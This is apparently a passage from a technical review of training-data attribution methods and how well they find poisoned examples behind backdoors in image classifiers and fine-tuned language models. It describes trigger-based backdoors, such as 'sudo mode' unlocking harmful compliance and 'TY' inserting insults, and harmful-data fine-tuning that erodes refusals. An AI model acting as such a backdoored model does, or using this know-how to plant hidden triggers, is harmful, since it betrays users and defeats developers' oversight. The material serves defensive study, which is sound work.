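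At the smaller learning rate, the estimate is almost exact. At the larger one, the first step overshoots the target and the second pulls the weights back. The estimate has the right sign but is more than three times too large. The factor of −1.38 also reverses the shift and makes it larger. Training can fail to be smooth if many steps do this, because the effect of a tiny change in the data would grow exponentially, and even an exact derivative would be accurate only for extremely small changes.

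For GPT-2, the effect of adding steps depended on the learning rate. Doubling the amount of text also doubled the number of steps, from 48 to 96. This lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 10⁻⁵.

Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. On the MNIST networks, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. The estimates could help users decide which scores to trust, although the researchers didn't test them on a language model.

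The error analysis also helps with choosing training data. At each step, a training procedure can score candidate examples by their predicted effect a few steps later and train the model on the best ones. A longer horizon captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. For a small MNIST network, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. The researchers also fully fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half of the candidates and measured test perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Choosing examples with the AdamW formula two steps ahead gave a perplexity of 1.89, choosing with the SGD formula gave 2.03, and scoring with the AdamW formula over a whole earlier run gave 1.96.

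### Many queries at once

An exact derivative is practical for a few queries but not for hundreds. MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For ResNet-9, each pass took about 15 minutes on one GPU, so 500 queries would take about 125 hours. Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single query, but the computation these methods need hardly grows with the number of queries.

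*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward passes by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass on a weighted sum of several queries gives the same weighted sum of their influence scores. The remaining problem is to recover each query's scores.

Suppose two queries have unknown influence scores of (2, 1) and (4, 2) for two training examples. A backward pass on the sum of the queries gives (6, 3). A forward pass through training then gives the dot product of each query's scores with (6, 3), which is 15 for the first query and 30 for the second. Dividing these by 45, the dot product of (6, 3) with itself, gives one third and two thirds. Multiplying (6, 3) by these fractions recovers both sets of scores exactly, because they point in the same direction. If they didn't, this would recover only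 the part of each that lies along their sum. More passes, on different combinations of queries, would recover more.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to reproduce the numerical scores as closely as possible, while SPELL is designed to make the forecasts equally accurate for all queries. The table gives the LDS for 500 queries. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 92 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories.

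| Backward passes | ResNet-9, 1% removed | ResNet-9, 5% removed | TinyStories, 1% removed | TinyStories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, SPELL | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 100, SPELL | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 500, exact MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

With a tenth of the backward passes, SPELL kept a little under 40% of the exact method's correlation when 1% of the data was missing. It did better than MAGE and the other practical ways of combining queries at both budgets. Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with EK-FAC or TRAK, so it isn't clear which approach would forecast best for the same total computation.

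MAGE did worse on this test even though it reproduced the numerical scores better. For 1,000 test images on ResNet-9, the queries' influence scores varied in size by more than eight orders of magnitude, and a quarter of the queries accounted for 99.2% of the total squared size. MAGE estimated the scores almost perfectly for those queries but poorly for many of the others. With 500 backward passes, its LDS was 0.92 for the quarter of queries with the largest influence scores and 0.35 for the quarter with the smallest, while SPELL's was 0.76 and 0.59. Exact MAGIC reached 0.88 even for the smallest quarter, so small influence scores aren't inherently unpredictable.

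### What an exact derivative can't fix

Much of the poor performance of earlier methods came from shortcuts in computing the derivative. TracIn leaves out later training, SOURCE averages over whole segments, and the SGD formula assumes the wrong optimiser. Influence functions assume that training has converged, and EK-FAC also approximates the curvature. MAGIC avoids these errors but still forecasts linearly, and its forecasts were nearly perfect for small random deletions when the randomness in training was held fixed.

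The same distinction applies to the results of Deng and colleagues, who attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order expansion. Their implementation also estimates the Hessian from products of individual gradients. To save memory, the Llama test averaged scores from ten small random selections of the weights, each of dimension 256. These shortcuts may explain much of the error. The Llama run had only 64 steps, fewer than its 100-step warm-up, so the learning rate apparently never reached the values listed. Chen and colleagues' language model trained for 256 steps with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the exact derivative still gave a correlation of 0.995. The models and types of removal differed, but the comparison suggests a linear forecast can work for short fine-tuning runs if the derivative is accurate.

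The linear approximation has clearer limits when a model trains from scratch. On ResNet-9, deleting 5% of the data instead of 1% lowered the exact method's correlation from 0.91 to 0.78, while the fine-tuned language model showed no such drop. Better curvature estimates can't prevent this drop, because the derivative is already exact. They also can't predict the variation between fresh runs, which would remain even if the response to the data were linear.

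Random deletions are also an easy test for a method that adds up individual scores. If 200 training examples all teach the same thing, deleting a random 1% of the training set removes about two of them, and the model can still learn it from the rest. Removing all 200 is a different kind of change. For the two identical examples in the opening section, each exact derivative is zero, yet removing both changes the output. A near-perfect LDS on random subsets is therefore weak evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing a whole group of similar examples.

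## Finding backdoor examples in the training data of image classifiers

Five studies from 2021 to 2024 tested whether influence scores can find the poisoned examples in the training data of image classifiers. The usual procedure is:

1. Start with a test image that contains the trigger and that the model misclassifies, such as a dog with a yellow square that it labels "truck".
2. Score every training image by its influence on that prediction.
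3. Inspect or remove the images at the top of the ranking.
4. Retrain on the rest and measure the attack success rate, the share of test images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

Some of the studies stop at step 3 and report precision (the share of the selected images that are poisoned) and recall (the share of the poisoned images that the method selects). Step 4 is a separate test, because a few missed images may be enough to keep the backdoor working.

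### How poisoned images hide one another

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights, shows the problem with exact numbers. Let w be the weight on the trigger, and suppose k identical poisoned images contain the trigger and have a target of 1. Training minimises

k · ½(w − 1)² + ½w²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = k/(k + 1), which is also the output on a new image that contains only the trigger.

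| Poisoned images in the training data | 20 | 19 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on the trigger | 0.952 | 0.950 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0 |

Removing one of 20 poisoned images lowers the output by 0.0024, and removing all of them lowers it by 0.95. The influence function estimates the effect of a single removal as 1/21², or 0.0023, which is close to the actual value. The 20 estimates add up to 0.045, about a twentieth of the effect of removing all 20 together.

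The poisoned images' small scores are a problem because a clean image can have a larger one. Suppose one clean image is the only example of some other feature, which has its own weight. That weight is ½, and it falls to 0 if we remove the image. If the attacked image has a tenth as much of this feature, removing the clean image changes the output by 0.05, about 20 times as much as removing a poisoned image does. A perfect leave-one-out ranking would therefore put the clean image above all 20 poisoned ones.

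The table also shows that removing only some of the poisoned images may not help. After we remove half of them, the output on the trigger is still 0.909.

### Averaging scores over many models

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, compared several influence measures on two small datasets. From MNIST they took about 1,000 training images of the digits 0 and 1, added a trigger to 100 of the 0s and relabelled them as 1s. From CoMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, they took about 800 images of A and B and poisoned some of the As in the same way. They trained 20 small convolutional networks on each dataset and averaged each training image's scores over all 20.

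On MNIST, every measure gave poisoned training images more influence on triggered test images than it gave clean training images. On CoMNIST, only TracIn and the cosine similarity of gradients did. Influence functions failed, as did the gradient inner product, which is cosine similarity without the division by the gradients' lengths.

This test is easy to pass because it compares the average score of the poisoned images with the averages of the two clean classes. A method can pass even if many clean images rank above individual poisoned ones. The defender needs at least one attacked image and enough computation for 20 training runs. K and Søgaard didn't remove the poisoned images and retrain, so their comparison only measures how well the methods find those images.

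They averaged over models because scores from single models were unstable. On the clean MNIST data, they trained pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights. The correlation between the two networks' scores was 0.04 for leave-one-out effects, 0.02 for influence functions, 0.78 for TracIn's checkpoint version and 0.96 for cosine similarity. When they compared averages over two separate sets of 20 networks, the correlation rose to about 0.60 for leave-one-out effects but stayed close to zero for influence functions.

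### Training on random subsets

In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a much smaller attack. They put a trigger on 20 of 49,970 CIFAR-10 training images (0.04%) and trained a ResNet-9. When they ranked the training images by influence function, only 2 of the 20 poisoned images were in the top 190.

To see whether a more accurate estimate would help, they measured the leave-one-out effects of 39 images by retraining: the ten with the highest influence scores, the ten with the lowest, and all the remaining poisoned images. Many of the poisoned images had effects nearly as small as those of clean images. With so few retrainings we can't say where the poisoned images would fall in a complete ranking, but the result is what we would expect from redundancy.

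Lin and colleagues also showed the redundancy directly. With 50 poisoned images in the training data, they trained models on random subsets of different sizes and recorded the probability of the attacker's label on a triggered test image. Leaving out up to half of the data did not change this probability, which varied with subset size only between about 10% and 50% of the full dataset.

Their method therefore measures what an image adds to smaller datasets:

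1. Choose an inclusion probability p from a range of values, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and include each training image with that probability.
2. Train a model on the subset and record the probability it gives to the wrong label on the attacked image.
3. Repeat this for many subsets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the recorded probabilities from which images were in each subset. The regression uses LASSO, a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, because only a few images should matter.

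Each coefficient estimates an image's average marginal effect, the average change in the output from adding that image to a random subset. In the ridge example, if each image is included with probability 0.1, adding one poisoned image raises the output by about 0.15 on average, more than 60 times its leave-one-out effect. If that probability is instead drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the total effect among the examples. Each of the 20 poisoned images then gets 0.952/20, or about 0.048.

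To limit false positives, Lin and colleagues gave each training image a "knockoff", a column of random inclusions that had no effect on training. They selected an image only if its coefficient was clearly larger than those the knockoffs got by chance.

For the attack with 20 poisoned images, the method had a precision of 95.3% and a recall of 58.8%, so it typically found about 12 of the 20 with hardly any false positives. With 50 poisoned images, precision was 96.9% and recall 54.4%. Using a range of p was important, since recall on the larger attack was only 3.2% with p fixed at 0.5 and half as many models. Training on random halves of the data therefore reveals very little about this backdoor, and LDS tests that use subsets of that size may also miss such effects.

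The selection was also specific to the attack. When Lin and colleagues planted three different triggers, each on 20 images, the method selected training images with the same trigger as the test image, with a precision of 96% to 97%. SCAn, a defence that looks for outliers in the model's activations, grouped nearly all the poisoned images together, along with many clean ones.

The defender needs one attacked image but no clean reference data. The main drawback is having to train about 2,500 models for the smaller attack and 12,500 for the larger. At the reported 108.5 seconds per model, training the larger set one model at a time would take about 16 days, although the same models can then be used for any number of attacked images. Fine-tuning an existing model on each subset took only 7.9 seconds but gave noisier results. With 20 poisoned images and the same number of models, recall fell to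 0.8%, and using six times as many models raised it to 64.8%.

Lin and colleagues judged these poisoning tests by precision and recall instead of by retraining without the selected images. At a recall of 54.4%, removing the selected images would leave about 23 of the 50 poisoned images. Their models trained on random halves of the data still learned the backdoor from about 25 poisoned images each, although they also had only half the clean images. Removing the images selected for one attacked image might therefore not remove the backdoor.

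### Correcting for gradient length

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives another reason why gradient scores fail to identify poisoned images. A trigger is easy to learn, so the model soon fits the poisoned images almost perfectly. Their gradients then become very small, so they get low gradient scores. The same happens with facts that a language model has learned well.

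In the ridge example, each poisoned image has a residual of 1/21, while the unusual clean image has a residual of 1/2. The attacked image contains the full trigger and a tenth of the clean image's feature. The inner product of the training gradient with the attacked image's output gradient is therefore 0.048 for each poisoned image and 0.05 for the clean one. Dividing each training gradient by its length changes these scores to 1 and 0.1, so all the poisoned images rank first.

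Hammoudeh and Lowd call this renormalisation. They demonstrated the problem on a dataset of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "airplane" (about 1.5% of the data). Models trained without the zeros assigned test zeros to the two classes almost at random, while models trained with them always chose "airplane", so the 150 zeros clearly caused this behaviour.

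None of the four standard estimators consistently placed zeros among the five most influential images for a test zero, although the zeros should have been easy to find. Influence functions ranked frogs at the top, even though frogs belong to the other class. The median loss on the zeros was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the CIFAR-10 images. After renormalisation, the top five were consistently zeros for every estimator, and a combined measure of precision and recall improved by up to 25 times.

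The best method was GAS (gradient aggregated similarity). Where TracIn adds up gradient inner products over saved checkpoints, GAS adds up cosine similarities:

GAS(z, z′) = Σ η · cos(∇L(z), ∇L(z′))

The sum runs over the checkpoints, each weighted by its learning rate η. GAS has two advantages over influence functions in this setting. It includes checkpoints from early in training, when the model hasn't yet learned the trigger and the poisoned images still have large losses. It also doesn't use the inverse Hessian, which lowers the scores of redundant examples. In the ridge example, the curvature is 21 for the trigger and 2 for the rare feature, so a renormalised influence function again scores the clean image slightly higher (0.05) than a poisoned one (0.048).

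A variant, GAS-L, renormalises each layer's gradient separately. In a ResNet-9 with a backdoor, the first and last layers had only 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so they could drown out evidence from the other layers.

Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested published attacks. For the image backdoor, they poisoned 150 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images (1.5%) by brightening one or four central pixels or by adding a faint noise pattern. In a second attack, they altered 50 of 25,000 images (0.2%) without changing their labels, to make the model misclassify one particular test image that had no trigger. On both attacks, GAS and GAS-L found most of the poisoned images and did much better than the estimators without renormalisation.

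Dividing by the gradient's length discards information about how far an example moved the weights, so a renormalised score no longer estimates a change in loss. It can still help find influential groups of training images to remove, even when the data is clean. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on unpoisoned data by removing the highest-ranked training images for an ordinary test image and retraining 20 models. At every amount of data removed, using the renormalised ranking led to at least as many misclassifications of the test image as using the original ranking.

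### Finding the attacked image as well

The defender may not know which test image has been attacked. Hammoudeh and Lowd look for it among a set of candidates by checking how the training examples' GAS influence scores are distributed for each candidate. The scores roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary image, but for an attacked image a separate cluster of training examples has very high scores.

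The FIT procedure calculates how far each score is from the median and divides the result by a measure of spread that outliers can't easily distort. It then takes the κ-th highest value for each candidate, where the defender chooses κ. With κ = 10, for example, a candidate stands out only if at least ten training examples have unusually high scores. One or two unusual clean images can't cause a false alarm, but an attack with fewer than κ poisoned examples is hard to detect.

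Once FIT has chosen a candidate, the defender removes the training examples with the most anomalous scores, retrains the model, recalculates the scores and repeats until the model no longer gives the candidate the attacker's label. The defender therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how many examples to remove. But the stopping rule guarantees success on the candidate, so that success isn't evidence that the method works. Stronger evidence would be that the trigger also stops working on other images and that few clean examples are removed. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that identifying one attacked image was enough to disable the attack on almost all the others, with very little clean data removed.

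The defender doesn't need to know the type of attack or have any data known to be clean. But the candidates must include an attacked image, and someone must have saved checkpoints during training.

### Groups with high mutual influence

In *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) look for poisoned examples without needing an attacked image. They assume that poisoned examples influence one another more than clean examples do, because the poisoned ones all teach the model the same unusual pattern.

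One method uses influence functions to estimate how removing each training example would change the model's prediction on every other one. It then builds a graph in which each point is an example, and the strength of the connection between two points is the average of their influences on each other. Finally, it searches for the group of points with the strongest average connection.

The defender has to fix the size of the group in advance, which means knowing or guessing how many examples are poisoned. If the size isn't fixed, the best group is always the single pair with the strongest connection, and that pair may be clean. In the ridge example, if two clean images share a feature that no other image has, removing one changes the output on the other by 0.17, compared with only 0.0024 for two of the 20 poisoned images. In a group of thousands, a few such pairs can't raise the average much.

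Sun and colleagues poisoned 5% or 10% of CIFAR-10 and trained a 32-layer residual network. They ranked the images, removed 1.5 times as many as they had poisoned, and retrained from scratch. Removing extra images allows for some errors, but it means that at least a third of the removed images were clean. The table shows the attack success rate (%) with 5% of the data poisoned. The spectral method looks for outliers in the model's activations, and the cosine method is a 2021 forerunner of GAS.

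| Trigger | No defence | Spectral method | Cosine method | Influence graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured pixels | 93.4 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| A natural feature of the image | 93.4 | 87.6 | 82.6 | 41.1 |
| A different pattern for each image | 93.4 | 91.4 | 84.3 | 57.2 |
| A mixture of two images | 93.4 | 87.8 | 75.5 | 34.7 |

All the methods removed the simple pixel trigger. The influence graph did much better than the others on the three subtler triggers, but the attack still succeeded from a third to more than half of the time. These attacks used far more poisoned data than the 0.04% that Lin and colleagues tested, so the results don't show whether the graph could find 20 poisoned images among 50,000.

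Computation is another limit, since a dataset of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs. Finding the best group exactly isn't practical, so Sun and colleagues use two approximate searches, one that adds images one at a time and one that merges small groups. The table gives the results for merging, which worked slightly better. The time for either search grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so doubling the dataset makes the search take about eight times as long.

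### Changing the attacked image

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, return to the usual procedure, with one attacked test image, but rank training examples by how their scores change when the image changes. They use EK-FAC to calculate each training image's influence on the attacked image. They then give the attacked image a random label, blur, rotate or recolour it, and calculate the influence again:

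Δ = influence on the changed image − influence on the original image

Across many such changes, the scores of poisoned images consistently fall, while those of clean images mostly stay similar or change in no consistent direction. The method flags a training image if its score falls by more than a threshold under all but a few of the changes, usually all but one.

Under cross-entropy, the loss for a label is a term shared by all labels minus that label's logit, so subtracting the losses for two labels cancels the shared term. If only the label changes, Δ therefore measures a training image's influence on the gap between the attacker's logit and the random label's logit. Unlike the gradient of the original loss, the gradient of this gap doesn't shrink when the model becomes confident in the attacker's label. The gradients of well-learned training images can still be small, so using Δ doesn't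 replace renormalisation.

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, and on CIFAR-100 with 0.25% poisoned (0.7% for the patch trigger). The smooth trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image. Witches' Brew makes small changes to training images, without changing their labels, so that the model misclassifies a particular test image. It isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. The table gives the retrieval results.

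| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC, precision (%) | EK-FAC, recall (%) | Δ-Influence, precision (%) | Δ-Influence, recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smooth trigger | 2.9 | 100 | 13.3 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, patch trigger | 2.8 | 67.1 | 17.6 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 0.8 | 17.4 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100, smooth trigger | 0.9 | 96.8 | 2.9 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100, patch trigger | 3.2 | 70.0 | 37.3 | 96.9 |
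| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.4 | 47.2 | 2.1 | 62.4 |

Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases for Δ-Influence and in three of the six for EK-FAC. Δ-Influence improves on EK-FAC mainly in precision, which is still low. For the smooth trigger on CIFAR-10, the table implies that Δ-Influence removed about 3,300 clean images along with the 500 poisoned ones. EK-FAC removed about 16,700, a third of the training set. Losing 3,300 of 50,000 images seems to do little harm, since test accuracy hardly fell, but the list has too many false positives to be used as evidence against any one image.

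For the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, changing only the label gave a recall of 97.5% but a precision of 4.0%. Changing only the image gave lower recall (68.9%) but higher precision (14.4%). Changing both gave the highest recall (99.1%) and precision (17.6%).

Li and colleagues chose the method's thresholds, and those of the rival methods, by measuring detection accuracy on a validation set. This requires knowing which examples are poisoned, although they describe the method as needing no knowledge of the attack. A defender with a single attacked image would have to set the thresholds some other way.

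Using more attacked images also helps. On Imagenette, a small dataset of larger photographs, Li and colleagues poisoned about 10% of the images with a patch trigger. With one attacked image, both methods removed the backdoor, but test accuracy after retraining was 79.7% for Δ-Influence and 68.7% for EK-FAC. Having ten attacked images made it possible to flag only the training images that EK-FAC scored highly for nearly all ten, which raised its precision to 48.9%, about the same as Δ-Influence achieved with one.

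The share of poisoned images a defender has to find depends on the attack. Removing the smooth trigger required finding nearly all of them, as in the ridge example, but the patch trigger could be removed without finding them all. In the extreme case, Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19% of the poisoned images, but removing the images it flagged ended the attack. Removing the other 81% of the poisoned images instead left the attack's success rate at 100%.

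Li and colleagues conclude that a few images were responsible for almost the whole effect. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the flagged set also contained roughly 2,800 clean images, and removing those could have helped disrupt the attack. A fairer test would remove only the 19% that were both flagged and poisoned. Still, a method with poor recall can evidently stop an attack, and one with good recall can fail if the poisoned images it misses are enough to implant the backdoor.

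They also tried starting from a known poisoned training image instead of an attacked test image. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the search found only 8.4% of the poisoned images and left the attack fully effective, although the same approach worked on CIFAR-100. The poisoned images in this attack don't share a trigger with the test image, so they may have little influence on one another even though together they change the model's prediction for the test image. That would also be a problem for the influence graph, which depends on strong connections between poisoned training images.

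## Finding backdoor examples in the fine-tuning data of language models

Developers usually teach language models to follow instructions by fine-tuning them on pairs of instructions and good responses. These pairs often come from crowdworkers or open-source projects, and the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that they are difficult to vet. An attacker can add pairs in which the instruction contains a trigger and the response shows an unwanted behaviour. Once someone notices the behaviour, a defender can try to trace it to the poisoned pairs, as with image classifiers.

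Backdoor examples are harder to find in a language model's fine-tuning data than in an image classifier's training data in one respect. An image classifier outputs a single label, but a language model's response may have hundreds of tokens, most of them unrelated to the backdoor.

### Gradients compared with activations

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two chat models with about 7 billion weights, using LoRA adapters. The training data consisted of harmful requests. If a request ended with a trigger such as "sudo mode", the response complied, and otherwise it refused. The researchers made three datasets, with one, three and five different triggers, and scored the training examples in four ways:

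- The Hessian-free score is the plain gradient inner product.
- LiSSA is the series method that Koh and Liang used, here with only ten steps.
- DataInf inverts a separate curvature matrix for each training example and averages the inverses. The exact calculation would average the matrices and then invert the result.
- Representation similarity, or RepSim, compares the model's final-layer activations at the last token of each example. It uses no gradients.

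The table gives accuracy, the percentage of test requests for which the top-ranked example had the same trigger as the request.

| Method | Llama, 1 trigger | Llama, 3 | Llama, 5 | Mistral, 1 trigger | Mistral, 3 | Mistral, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-free | 72.0 | 32.7 | 42.6 | 82.0 | 39.0 | 20.0 |
| LiSSA | 72.0 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 82.0 | 39.0 | 20.0 |
| DataInf | 73.0 | 52.0 | 26.0 | 79.0 | 31.0 | 16.3 |
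| RepSim | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.7 |

Part of the decline comes from the test itself. Each category had 300 training examples, so if the requests without a trigger formed one category, a random choice would be right 50% of the time with one trigger, 25% with three and 17% with five. DataInf did no better than chance on Mistral with five triggers, but the gradient scores on Llama were still somewhat better than chance. This split also means that at least half of each dataset was poisoned, far more than a defender would normally expect.

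### Harmful examples among harmless ones

A second experiment used less poisoned data and no trigger. Li, Zhao and colleagues mixed 20 harmful requests and their compliant responses with 20, 60 or 230 harmless examples. Fine-tuning on even the most diluted mixture made Llama comply with about 90% of new harmful requests, up from 0.24% before fine-tuning. The table shows how often the top-ranked example for Llama was harmful. Coverage is the share of harmful examples among the top 20.

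| Harmful and harmless examples | Hessian-free (%) | LiSSA (%) | DataInf (%) | RepSim (%) | RepSim, coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| 20 and 60 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.7 |
| 20 and 230 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 | 51.3 |

In the last row, a random choice would be right 8% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.1% means something systematic pushed harmless examples to the top. Gradient length is a likely cause. The same researchers later found that short responses tend to have longer gradients, because the loss is an average over the response's tokens. A harmless example with a very long gradient could then rank first for almost every query.

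RepSim nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but its coverage fell to about half. On Mistral it fell to 16.1%, or about three of the 20 harmful examples. RepSim can therefore show an investigator what kind of data caused the problem, but it misses too many harmful examples to clean the dataset.

### Three proposed causes

Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results to damping, unfinished convergence and the definition of influence itself. They argue that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost irrelevant. If the rank of H is much lower than its dimension, they say, (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, with an error of about ‖H‖/λ². Multiplying every score by the same 1/λ doesn't change the ranking, so the ranking would depend only on the gradient inner products.

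A low-rank Hessian doesn't justify this conclusion by itself, because the damped multiplier 1/(c + λ) is close to 1/λ only if the curvature c is much smaller than λ. With λ = 0.1 and c = 10, the multiplier is about 0.1, whereas 1/λ is 10. A low-rank Hessian has no curvature in most directions, but for the Gauss–Newton Hessian under cross-entropy, every training gradient lies entirely within the directions that do have curvature.

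LiSSA and the Hessian-free score gave almost the same results in most tests, but this may be because LiSSA was run for only ten steps, whereas Koh and Liang had used 5,000. Ignoring damping, ten steps of the series give a multiplier of 10.5 for a curvature of 0.01 and 10.9 for a curvature of 0.001, while the exact values are 100 and 1,000. Ten steps therefore give directions of low curvature almost equal weight.

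DataInf introduces a different error by averaging the damped inverses for each training example instead of inverting the damped average curvature. Suppose the damping term λ is 0.1 and a direction has a curvature of 2 for one training example and 0 for another. The average curvature is 1, so the damped inverse is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Averaging the two separate inverses, 1/2.1 and 1/0.1, gives about 5.24, nearly six times as much.

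The researchers didn't test EK-FAC, which usually estimates curvature better. It might not have solved the retrieval problem, though, since *Δ-Influence* found that EK-FAC scores often failed to separate poisoned images from clean ones.

RepSim was accurate throughout fine-tuning, while the accuracy of the gradient scores was unstable. This instability is consistent with how gradients change as a model converges and learns its training examples, but the result doesn't show how much of the error comes from that change.

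They consider the definition of influence the most fundamental problem, because it depends on changes in the weights, which may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful data moved the weights by a distance of 0.13, as did fine-tuning it on harmless data. But the harmful data raised the rate of compliance by about 91 percentage points, while the harmless data raised it by 0.24 percentage points.

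Influence functions take the dot product of the weight change with the gradient of the output, so the predicted effect depends on the direction of the update as well as its length. If the output gradient is (1, 0), then to first order a weight change of (0.13, 0) raises the output by 0.13, while a change of (0, 0.13), which has the same length, has no effect.

### What counted as a correct answer

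The backdoor experiment tested how well a score retrieves training examples with the same trigger as the test prompt. Li, Zhao and colleagues assumed that these examples were the most influential and didn't check by removing them and retraining. The assumption is doubtful when there are several triggers, because the dataset pairs the same harmful requests with different triggers. Training on an example with the same request and another trigger reinforces much of the same response, so that example might be the most influential, but a score that ranked it first would be marked wrong.

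The test is also a poor measure of prediction because of redundancy among the 300 examples for each trigger. It probably favours RepSim as well, because RepSim uses the activations at the last token and the triggers came at the end of the instructions.

In one experiment, the researchers did retrain models, but on three ordinary tasks rather than on backdoors. They selected the top-ranked training examples for each test input, then trained new models on the combined selections. Models trained on RepSim's selections were better at classifying emotions and transforming sentences than models trained on selections made with gradient scores. On simple maths problems, all the methods did about as well as the full dataset. This suggests that RepSim can help choose useful training data, but not that it can predict the effect of deleting a poisoned example.

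The conference version, published in November 2025, still concludes that influence functions perform poorly on large language models in most settings. That conclusion is too broad for prediction, because Paulo and colleagues later used EK-FAC on a LoRA-trained model of about the same size and correctly predicted the rough ranking of retrained models by misalignment.

### Gradients at the activations

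The same four researchers combined the two approaches in a method called RepT, short for representation gradient tracing. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, still use a gradient, but take it with respect to the model's activations instead of its weights. It describes how the activations would have to change to make the response more likely. The method works as follows:

1. Choose the layer whose activations differ most from those of the layer before it. If there is no clear choice, use the last layer.
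2. For each example, record the activations H at the last token of the instruction.
3. Record the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response.
4. Join H and g into one list, the example's signature, and score two examples by the cosine similarity of their signatures.

A single layer of weights shows why this might help with examples that the model has already learned. As in K-FAC, the weight gradient for one token is the outer product of the layer's input a and output gradient d, so the inner product of two tokens' gradients is (a·a′)(d·d′), which is small when the output gradients are small. The dot product of two RepT signatures is instead the sum H·H′ + g·g′, in which H·H′ can stay large even when the gradients are small.

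Suppose two poisoned examples have the same activations, of length 1, and the same gradient, of length 0.01 because the model fits both well. The dot product of their activations is 1, and that of their gradients is 0.0001. The weight-gradient score multiplies these to get 0.0001, while the similarity of their signatures adds them to get 1.0001. As the model learns the examples, the weight-gradient score therefore falls almost to zero, while the signature similarity stays near 1. In the researchers' tests on harmful data, using both parts of the signature worked better than either alone.

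The backdoor test used 5,000 ordinary instructions, 5% of which were poisoned by adding the letters "TY" before the instruction and an insult to the response. After LoRA fine-tuning, three models with 7 or 8 billion weights included an insult in their responses to more than 99% of new instructions with the trigger. Two other tests used 250 harmful examples among 5,000, and 100 false statements among 1,000, in which the symbol for sodium replaced the one for silver. The table gives the share of correct examples in the top ten for Qwen2.5-7B. LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity and accounts for the Adam optimiser.

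| Method | Backdoor | Harmful data | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Influence function | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| DataInf | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| LESS | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

On the backdoor, RepT's precision in the top 250 was still at least 0.997 for all three models, so it found almost every poisoned example. Most of the weight-gradient methods were close to chance. The same influence function was nearly perfect on the false statements, so model size alone can't explain its failure on the backdoor.

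The content of the examples probably explains much of the difference. The false statements are all about silver, and that alone sets them apart from the rest of the data. The poisoned instructions cover all kinds of subjects, and their responses are ordinary apart from the insult. A gradient averaged over the whole response mostly reflects that ordinary text, especially since the model has already learned to produce the insult.

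The poisoned examples shown in the RepT paper, however, all contain the same trigger and the same insult, so a defender who had seen one insulting response could find the others with a text search. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues use this kind of repetition to find poisoned examples without gradients. They compare responses by their word statistics and find that the poisoned ones form tight clusters. RepT would be more useful if it also worked when the wording varied, but its near-perfect scores don't show this because its backdoor test doesn't examine varied wording.

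The researchers also didn't retrain the model without the examples that RepT found. A cosine similarity of 0.9 doesn't correspond to any particular change in the model's output, so the score measures resemblance, even though the paper calls it "influence".

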